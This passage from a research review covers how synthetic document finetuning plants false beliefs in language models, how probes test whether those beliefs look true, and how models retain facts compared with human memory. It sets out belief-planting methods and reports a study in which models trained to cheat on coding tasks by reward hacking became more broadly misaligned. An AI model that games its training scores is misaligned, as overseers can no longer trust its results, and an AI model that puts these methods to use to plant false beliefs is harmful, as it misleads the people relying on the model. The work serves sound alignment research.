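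A model could pass many of these tests by role-playing someone who believes the claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current tests can't distinguish this from belief. Slocum and colleagues tried to do so by creating situations in which acting on the false claim would cause harm. The SDF models were much more likely to stick to subtle claims and claims about past events than an ordinary model told to pretend to believe them. This is some evidence against role-play, but a model may also role-play beliefs it considers harmful. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether SDF has worked is much the same problem as finding out what any other model believes.

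A newer experiment suggests that a model can reason from a claim in varied ways without having stored it in its weights, so using a claim to answer indirect questions is weak evidence of lasting knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand claims, with the relevant claim in the prompt before each document. They then put new claims in the model's prompt. On questions about the claims' consequences and on numerical estimates, the model used most types of claim nearly as often as models that had learned them through synthetic document finetuning (SDF), but it gave them up more readily when challenged.

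### What it means for a claim to look true

To test internal representation, Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish true statements from false ones. Such a probe calculates:

probability that a statement is true = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the model's activation vector at the end of the statement, w is the direction that best separates the training examples, b is an offset, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

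The researchers trained the standard probes on 200 statements that put real people, places and organizations in the right or wrong category, such as a statement that an airline is a company. None of these statements concerned the planted claims. They then applied the probes to multiple-choice questions about each claim, once with the false answer filled in and once with the true one. They counted planting as successful on a question only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

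By this measure, most SDF claims looked true, except for some of the egregious ones. The same held for claims in the prompt, even though the prompted models often abandoned them when challenged. Passing the standard probe therefore shows only that a claim's activations fall on the same side of one boundary as those for ordinary true statements, which doesn't establish that the model firmly knows the claim.

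An invented example with two dimensions shows how a planted claim can look true to one probe and false to another. A positive score means true:

| Statement | Activation | Score with w = (1, 0) | Score with w = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary falsehood | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Planted falsehood | (0.5, −1) | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both probes classify the ordinary statements correctly, but only the probe that also uses the second dimension detects the planted falsehood. A probe trained only on ordinary statements does not need that dimension to classify them.

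Slocum and colleagues looked for such directions with a stricter test called adversarial probing. They used SDF to teach 20 false claims and 20 true ones to one copy of Llama 3.1 8B. They added 20 facts they had not planted, then trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Including planted truths made it harder for the probe to succeed by classifying everything from synthetic documents as false. It also reduced the chance that the probe was using the traces of recent training that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found.

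These probes detected most of the planted falsehoods, but they missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. When the researchers left out the planted truths, the probes detected more of the claims about earlier events, so SDF had left some trace of how the model learned them.

A probe may succeed for reasons other than the model disbelieving a claim. One of the adversarial probes relied partly on features associated with hypothetical situations and with how ordinary something is. The synthetic documents also used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did, which may have helped the probe identify the claims.

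Sutradhar and Roger used a different method, which translates activations in the middle of the network into words. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while the model answered. These words were no more prominent for a claim the model had learned through SDF than for true facts it recalled, but they were more prominent for false claims it had not trained on. This supports the idea that SDF can make a claim look true internally, though a model could still represent doubt in a way those words don't capture.

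### Why basic falsehoods remain brittle

A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to critique a text containing it. When researchers gave models full accounts of the true and false versions of a fact and asked which was more likely, neither synthetic document finetuning (SDF) nor prompting made them reliably choose the false version if it was egregiously false.

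Egregious claims required more training text than plausible ones. Models usually came to believe the more plausible claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens, while belief in egregious claims kept rising with more documents. Repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, with the same number of training steps, did little to weaken belief in plausible claims. For an egregious claim about comments in computer code, it reduced the share of answers supporting the claim from 80 to 50 percent.

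In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues labeled every synthetic document as text designed to make language models believe something false. The warning weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on less egregious ones. It may have mattered only when the model already had strong reasons to reject the claim.

One explanation is that egregious claims conflict with many pretraining facts. A false result for the Kansas vote mainly contradicts reports about that vote. An inverse-cube law of gravity contradicts the usual formula and much of the model's pretraining knowledge about planetary orbits, tides and spaceflight. Training on the new formula may leave most of that knowledge unchanged, so a question that draws on it can bring back the original answer.

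This would make the claim hard to plant even if the model's original answer to the direct question were easy to replace. But basic facts also tend to appear often in pretraining data, and the study did not separate the two influences. Separating them would require invented facts that appear equally often but differ in how many other facts depend on them.

### Does prior belief predict the result?

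Slocum and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions before fine-tuning and recorded the probability it assigned to the false answers. These probabilities were a fairly good predictor of how well SDF would work, explaining nearly 60 percent of the variation among the 24 claims on most tests. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a weaker predictor.

The predictor was related to the model's level of belief after training, which is different from how much training changed that belief. A claim the model already partly believed could end up with a higher level of belief than an implausible one, even if SDF raised both by the same amount.

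*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* measures the change directly, using truth probes on two smaller Llama 3 models. For the 8-billion-weight model, the results were:

| Planted claim | Documents | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 40,000 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Arithmetic gives different results in different places | 80,000 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
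| Astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024 | 60,000 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The baking claim rose by 0.38 but still finished far below the others. The arithmetic claim rose most, but the model also saw twice as many documents about it. With only three claims and unequal amounts of text, these figures can't show how prior belief affects the outcome.

The post also examines statements that should become more likely if a planted claim is true. Those with lower initial probabilities tended to rise more (rank correlation −0.67), and the post concludes that extreme confidence doesn't make a belief stable. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because high probabilities have less room to rise: one that starts at 0.95 can gain only 0.05. Random errors in the first measurement would also make extreme values appear to move toward the middle, although unrelated statements showed no consistent trend. The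 result is compatible with Slocum and colleagues' result, because an unlikely claim can become much more convincing and still be less convincing than one that started out plausible.

Related beliefs didn't always change along with the planted one. After training on the baking instructions, the average probability the probe assigned to statements that should follow from them rose by 0.27 in the 3-billion-weight model. In the larger model it fell by 0.02, even though training had partly instilled belief in the instructions themselves.

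Training on the false claims also made ordinary truths and falsehoods harder to distinguish. In the larger model, the difference between their average probabilities fell from 0.88 to about 0.73. But the difference also fell to 0.75 after training on mathematics problems, so a change in the subject of the training data may explain much of the effect.

### Which documents worked

Slocum and colleagues began with flawed documents that contained vague statements, contradictions and placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then revised them in different ways. Belief increased substantially when they made the documents consistent with the universe context or stated the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less. Whether they cited famous experts, invented ones or nobody in particular made no clear difference.

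With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using a larger number of distinct writing prompts barely changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in other contexts, such as indirect questions. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can learn to repeat a fact without learning to use it.

Instructions to pretend had a stronger effect than warnings. A model trained on conversations with instructions to pretend that the claim was true stopped supporting it once the researchers removed the instructions. It had apparently learned to give the false answers only as part of a role.

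SDF can also make a planted topic more prominent than a pretraining fact would be. A model trained on false information about an ALS drug sometimes mentioned the drug when asked for advice on a career in healthcare policy. Using fewer synthetic documents or mixing in ordinary text makes the topic less prominent in the model's activations, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also found. Mixing in ordinary text is usually the better choice, because using fewer documents can weaken the model's belief in the claim.

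### Resemblance and later training

Slocum and colleagues tested their models soon after SDF and did not train them on unrelated text to see whether the planted claims lasted. A planted claim could therefore resemble pretraining knowledge on every test and still fade sooner. Many of Wen and Zhang's edits faded even though the model strongly favored them at first.

Planted claims can also fail to influence later learning as intended. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores a task. Learning to do this can make a model misbehave more broadly, but earlier work had found that a prompt describing the hacks as acceptable can prevent the broader misbehavior. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same result by training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way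 to find flaws.

The model adopted this view in direct questions, indirect tasks and debates. The researchers then trained it on programming problems that it could pass by cheating. The documents made its misalignment worse, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without them. Describing the cheating as acceptable in the training prompt did prevent misalignment in the model without the documents.

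SDF worked better when it created a new association. When other documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, models that later learned to reward hack adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add associations predictably but has trouble overriding existing ones. Their experiment shows that a model can pass the usual tests of belief while an older association still shapes what it learns next. However, it concerned an attitude toward behavior and did not measure how long a factual claim lasts.

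## Human memory as a model for fact retention

Researchers often describe forgetting in language models with terms from human memory, such as forgetting curves, spaced review and consolidation, and some have built training methods on the comparison. The comparison is most useful when a finding about people leads to a testable prediction about how long a model will retain a fact. Many of the similarities only give a new name to something already known from training experiments.

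### Forgetting curves

In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus studied his own forgetting by learning lists of nonsense syllables and relearning them later. *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* explains how he scored the results:

savings after time t = (L − Lₜ) / L

Hermann Ebbinghaus measured retention by savings, the fraction of the original learning time he saved when relearning a list. A list that took 20 minutes to learn and 12 minutes to relearn gives savings of 0.4, even if he could not recite any of it before relearning. The equivalent for a model is how much faster it relearns a fact it no longer outputs than it learns a similar new one.

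Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with one person, who spent 70 hours learning lists and relearning them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. The results were similar to Ebbinghaus's, with forgetting that was fast at first and then slowed. Ebbinghaus had fitted both a power function and a logarithmic one to his data, and the decay law that Chang and colleagues found in pretraining could likewise be either.

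A forgetting curve that resembles the human one is weak evidence that a model forgets for the same reason. If half of a model's facts lose half their strength every 100 steps and the other half do so every 1,000 steps, average strength falls by 28 percent in the first 100 steps but by only 7 percent between steps 1,000 and 1,100. The decline slows because the fragile facts are almost gone by then, even though no fact has become more durable.

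In *FOREVER*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly Qwen3-0.6B forgot as they fine-tuned it on a series of language tasks. Its loss on earlier tasks rose about seven times as fast during the first 60 steps of a new task (an average of 0.0023 per step) as between steps 240 and 300 (0.0003 per step).

The weight updates also shrank during each task, which could slow forgetting without any deeper resemblance to human memory, but the paper's figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The training method, FOREVER, measures time in "model days", each equal to the total weight change over the first 24 steps of a task. Seven model days would take 168 steps if the updates stayed the same size, and more than 300 if they shrank as fast as the forgetting rate did. In practice, they took about 140 to 180. This comparison would be misleading if the learning rate was still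 rising during the first 24 steps, because those steps would then change the weights unusually little.

The early losses could also come from the sudden collapse that Palit and colleagues found when a model starts learning new facts of a similar kind. FOREVER's curve also starts with each new task, whereas a human forgetting curve starts when the person learns the material. An average over earlier tasks doesn't show whether the oldest ones fade more slowly than the recent ones.

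Time also works differently for a model, which forgets nothing when it isn't being trained. FOREVER's model days and the cumulative learning rate that Xu and colleagues used both measure how much training could have disturbed a memory. This has some practical value, since timing FOREVER's replay by weight change instead of by steps raised the average score across tasks from 41.3 to 42.5.

### The spacing effect

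People usually remember more when they spread their study over separate sessions. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 317 experiments on this effect. Across 271 comparisons with equal study time, people recalled 47.3 percent of the material after spaced study and 36.7 percent after massed study, in which they studied each item without a break. Spacing had no effect or reduced recall in only 12 of the comparisons.

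The best gap between study sessions grew with the delay before the test. For a test one day after the last session, a gap of about a day worked better than a few minutes. For tests more than a month later, the best gaps were longer than a day. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008) likewise note that intermediate gaps tend to work best.

The spacing effect is widespread but not universal. Kornmeier, Spitzer and Sosic-Vasic (2014) point out in *Very Similar Spacing-Effect Patterns in Very Different Learning/Practice Domains* that it also occurs in other vertebrates and in invertebrates, which suggests a basic learning mechanism. *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning* found consistent benefits when sessions were a week apart, but *No Robust Effect of Distributed Practice on the Short- and Long-Term Retention of Mathematical Procedures* found no reliable benefit for such procedures.

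These experiments measure the delay from the last study session, so people in the spaced condition don't have an advantage from having studied more recently. This matters for models because a simple account of forgetting predicts opposite results depending on when the delay starts. The example below uses the decay line from pretraining, with a = 0.25 and complete forgetting after 25,000 steps. Each of two exposures adds one unit to a fact's strength, and each gain fades separately.

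| When the test takes place | Exposures 10 steps apart | Exposures 1,000 steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps after the first exposure | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 steps after the last exposure | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Spacing appears to help in the first row because the second exposure is more recent. In the second row, which matches the human experiments, spacing hurts because the first exposure has had longer to fade.

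One explanation of the spacing effect in humans is that people pay less attention to material that still feels familiar. The nearest equivalent in a model is that training changes the weights less when the model already predicts the text well. This alone does not produce a spacing benefit. If each exposure closes half the gap between a fact's current strength and its full strength of 1, two exposures in a row raise it from 0 to 0.75. If its strength falls from 0.5 to 0.2 between exposures, the second raises it only to 0.6.

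Spacing helps under the human test conditions only if something makes the spaced memory fade more slowly afterward. *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex* proposes that synaptic consolidation after study does this in the brain, and its model reproduces most of the spacing pattern. Ordinary training includes no step designed to make spaced facts fade more slowly, but this might still happen indirectly, for example if the text between exposures disrupts the fragile ways of retrieving a fact and the next exposure strengthens those that remain.

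### A spacing effect that comes from recency

Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, report a spacing effect in an artificial memory system. They stored sentences as embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), added more noise to the older ones, and retrieved them by similarity to a query. They did not train a language model on the facts, so their results concern retrieval from a collection of vectors, not forgetting in a model's weights.

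Barman and colleagues gave a system each of 100 facts three times and tested retrieval on day 30. The system retrieved 99 percent of the facts when the repetitions were spread over two weeks, 38 percent when they were spread over two days, and 23 percent when they all came within two minutes. But at the test, the most recent copy was about two weeks old in the two-week group and 30 days old in the two-minute group. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in age may explain the whole effect. The experiment therefore corresponds to the first row of the table above, whereas human experiments correspond to the second.

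### Spaced review during training

Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, applied a flashcard schedule to continued pretraining. Their method, Spaced Repetition Training, uses SuperMemo-2, an algorithm that schedules when a person should next see a card. Each training example has its own review interval and a recall score from 0 to 5. The score is determined by the model's perplexity on the example, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text.

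An example that scores below 3 comes due again after one step. Otherwise, the first interval is one step, the second is six, and each later one is the previous interval multiplied by an "ease factor". This factor starts at 2.5 and changes after each review, but never falls below 1.3:

change in ease factor = 0.1 − (5 − q) × [0.08 + 0.02 × (5 − q)]

An example that always scores 5 would return after 1, 6, 17 and then 50 steps. The scheduler applies the same rule to old and new text and reserves up to a fifth of each batch for old examples.

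The researchers compared this schedule with training only on new text and with uniform replay, which uses the same share of old text but picks examples at random. For Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, trained on changes to Wikipedia, the results were:

| Training | Questions about older Wikipedia text | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 77.6% |
| New text only | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| Uniform replay | 46.2% | 6.8% |
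| Spaced review | 51.6% | 76.7% |

The lead over uniform replay on Wikipedia questions was 5.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a test of 500 questions. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, the lead was 23.8 points (49.0 against 25.2 percent). A third method, which always replayed the examples the model predicted worst, scored 27.4 percent on the older questions but did best on the new ones.

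Some of these results suggest problems other than forgetting. TinyLlama scored only 11.7 percent after training on new text alone, although guessing among the four options would give 25 percent. A model that had only forgotten the facts should not do worse than chance, so it may have stopped answering in the required format. The mathematics results come from one training run per method, so a single failed run could explain why uniform replay did so much worse than no replay.

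The settings also leave little opportunity to space repeated reviews. Each batch holds 512 examples, about 102 of them old, so one pass through the 31,729 new Wikipedia examples takes roughly 77 steps, enough to replay about 7,900 of the 31,729 old ones. Since all the old examples come due within the first few steps, most would never be reviewed. Unless the runs were much longer than the paper indicates, the spacing of repeated reviews can't explain the gain.

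TinyLlama's results also varied in ways the schedule doesn't easily explain. Accuracy on older questions was 49.6 percent when old text could fill up to 20 percent of each batch, but 23.4 percent with a limit of 35 percent and 27.4 percent with a limit of 95 percent. On programming questions, starting the ease factor at 1.5 instead of 2.5 lowered accuracy from 22.6 to 13.2 percent, even though the ease factor has no effect until an example's third successful review. Repeating each run several times would show how much of the reported gain comes from the schedule.

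Atreya and colleagues tested the models at the end of training, while reviews were still taking place. They did not follow the last review with unrelated training, so the experiment does not test whether spaced facts last longer. The paper's appendix also describes the questions as coming from articles the models did not train on, which would make them a test of general knowledge rather than of the reviewed facts.

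FOREVER provides a better comparison of schedules because it held the amount of replay constant. For each task it kept 2 percent of the training examples to replay later:

| Model days in the replay schedule | Average score | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7, 15, … | 42.5 | −2.8 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, … | 42.3 | −2.6 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, … | 40.9 | −3.6 |
| 15, 7, 4, 2, 1 | 37.2 | −7.8 |

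Schedules with growing gaps did best, but the intervals from human memory research had no clear advantage over simple doubling. The schedule restarts with every new task, so old tasks are replayed frequently each time, whereas in human spaced review the gaps usually grow over the life of a memory. The result supports replaying old material when the model is losing it fastest, which makes sense whether or not its memory works like a person's.

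The closest result to a human spacing effect comes from image classifiers. Kang, Seifer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Your Best and Get Enough Rest for Continual Learning*, put several altered versions of each image in the same batch and made fewer passes through the data. This kept the total number of training images the same but lengthened the interval before the model returned to each image. Intervals three or four times the usual length worked best, and longer ones reduced the benefit.

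Recency does not explain this gain, because the longer passes made each image's last appearance earlier on average. But seeing several versions of an image together may help by itself. In one comparison, this change alone raised average accuracy from 77.2 to 79.7 percent, and adding another training objective raised it to 81.3 percent. A test with facts would keep the batches alike and vary only the gap between exposures.

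### Interference between similar memories

Decay theories attribute human forgetting to the passage of time, while interference theories attribute it to competition from other memories. Barman and colleagues write that the evidence increasingly favors interference, because later learning speeds up forgetting, especially when the new material resembles the old. They also describe the "new theory of disuse", which distinguishes how easily a person can retrieve a memory from how firmly it is stored, and holds that competition mainly makes retrieval harder.

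Of the human findings discussed here, interference has the closest counterpart in language models. Training on one fact can change the answer to another because their internal representations overlap, as in the associative-memory model described earlier. The traces that O'Neill and colleagues found in log-probability also fit the idea that a memory can become hard to retrieve before it disappears.

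Barman and colleagues' own evidence for interference is less direct. Their system penalized older memories by a fixed formula, and they fitted a power-law exponent to its forgetting curve, with a larger exponent meaning faster forgetting. The exponent was 0.009 without added competitors and 0.460 with 10,000 unrelated sentences in the collection, close to the human value of about 0.5. They conclude that competition, not time, causes the forgetting. But their search fails only when another sentence ranks higher than the correct one, so removing competitors was bound to remove most failures. The curve depends on the age penalty as well as competition, because without the penalty older memories would be no harder to find than newer ones. The researchers also chose settings within a range that gives a human-like exponent.

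Interference can be more severe in neural networks than in people. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on addition problems involving the number one and then on problems involving two. The network rapidly lost the first set as it learned the second, an effect they called catastrophic interference. They also modeled an experiment in which people learn one list of word pairs and then new partners for the same words. People forget some of the first list but usually keep a good part of it, while the network lost nearly all of it.

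### A fast store and a slow one

In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed why people avoid such severe losses. In their account, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores the details of an experience. It later replays them to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which changes only slightly with each replay. Replay can happen during sleep, rest or deliberate recall. The hippocampus also uses sparse patterns of activity, so the patterns for similar experiences overlap less.

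The slow changes let the neocortex learn what many experiences have in common. McClelland and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learns statements about living things, such as that a robin can grow, move and fly. When training mixes the statements and changes the network in small steps, the network represents similar animals in similar ways and can apply what it learns about one bird to another. Training intensively on one new item would change the shared connections to fit that item. Replay avoids this by mixing new memories with old ones.

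Pretraining resembles the slow system, since it mixes many subjects and changes the weights in small steps. Ordinary fine-tuning has no separate fast store, so it writes new facts into the weights that hold the old ones, usually in a short burst and without the earlier material. The theory therefore predicts that fine-tuning will damage older knowledge and that mixing in old examples will reduce the damage. Experiments with replay support both predictions, although Zucchet and colleagues found that replay did not prevent the initial drop.

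Engineers can add the missing fast store outside the model. Dharshan Kumaran, a neuroscientist at DeepMind and a co-author of a 2016 update of the theory, told R&D World that the theory inspired parts of a system that learned to play computer games. That system kept recent games in a memory buffer and replayed them in mixed order during training. A prompt can also act as a temporary fast store, and distillation can then move its facts into the weights. O'Neill and colleagues tried this, but they did not interleave the new facts with earlier ones, a step that is essential according to the theory.

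The theory also describes learning without the fast system. People with severe damage to the hippocampus can gradually learn material they encounter many times, but they can often use it only in the context in which they learned it. This resembles a model that can complete a repeated sentence but can't answer a reworded question. The two problems may have different causes, however, and training a model on varied examples can fix much of its problem without adding a second memory system.

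### Do older memories become stronger?

In the nineteenth century, the French psychologist Théodule Ribot observed that brain damage often destroys recent memories while sparing older ones. McClelland and colleagues cite later studies of damage to the hippocampus in which this pattern extended back 15 years or more. They attribute it to consolidation, the gradual process by which the neocortex becomes able to support a memory without the hippocampus.

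Memories could also seem to become more durable with age because weaker ones disappear first. Experiments on animals rule this out as the full explanation. In two studies of rats, damage within a day of learning reduced performance to chance. Rats with later damage performed much better, even though they were tested after a longer delay. The loss of weaker memories can explain why the remaining ones are strong, but not why a whole group would perform better after a longer delay.

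If language models resemble human memory in this respect, a fact should survive damage better when time has passed since the model learned it, even with no further exposures. No experiment discussed so far shows this. In Hubble, memory of the early texts faded, and the clearest benefit of early exposure came when the model trained on the same material again later.

The OLMo 2 experiment with inserted documents could be used to test whether older traces last longer, because early and late documents had left equally strong traces by the end of the run. The test would compare how much of each survived post-training. If the older traces survived better, the reason could still be that the fragile ones had already been lost. The evidence for consolidation would be stronger if the model recalled a group of facts better after a longer delay, with no further exposures and the same damage before the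 test. Temporary recoveries like those Palit and colleagues observed would not be enough, because they do not reflect stronger storage.

### What the human findings predict

If interference causes forgetting, similar facts should damage one another more, and reducing their overlap or mixing in old examples should help. Experiments have supported these predictions. Complementary learning systems theory adds a reason to introduce new facts slowly alongside old ones. However, it is mainly about what will happen to the older knowledge, and less about how long a new fact will last once replay stops.

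The forgetting curve adds little beyond the decay that researchers can measure directly in a model. The spacing effect implies that gaps between exposures will improve retention even when the delay since the last exposure is the same, a distinct prediction that the language-model studies here do not test. Consolidation leads to the strongest prediction of the three but has the least support.

A pretraining fact may therefore last only because it appeared many times in the training data, with no process that strengthens it afterward. If so, a fact learned late would not become more durable with time alone. To last, it would need more exposures or later training that disturbs it less.
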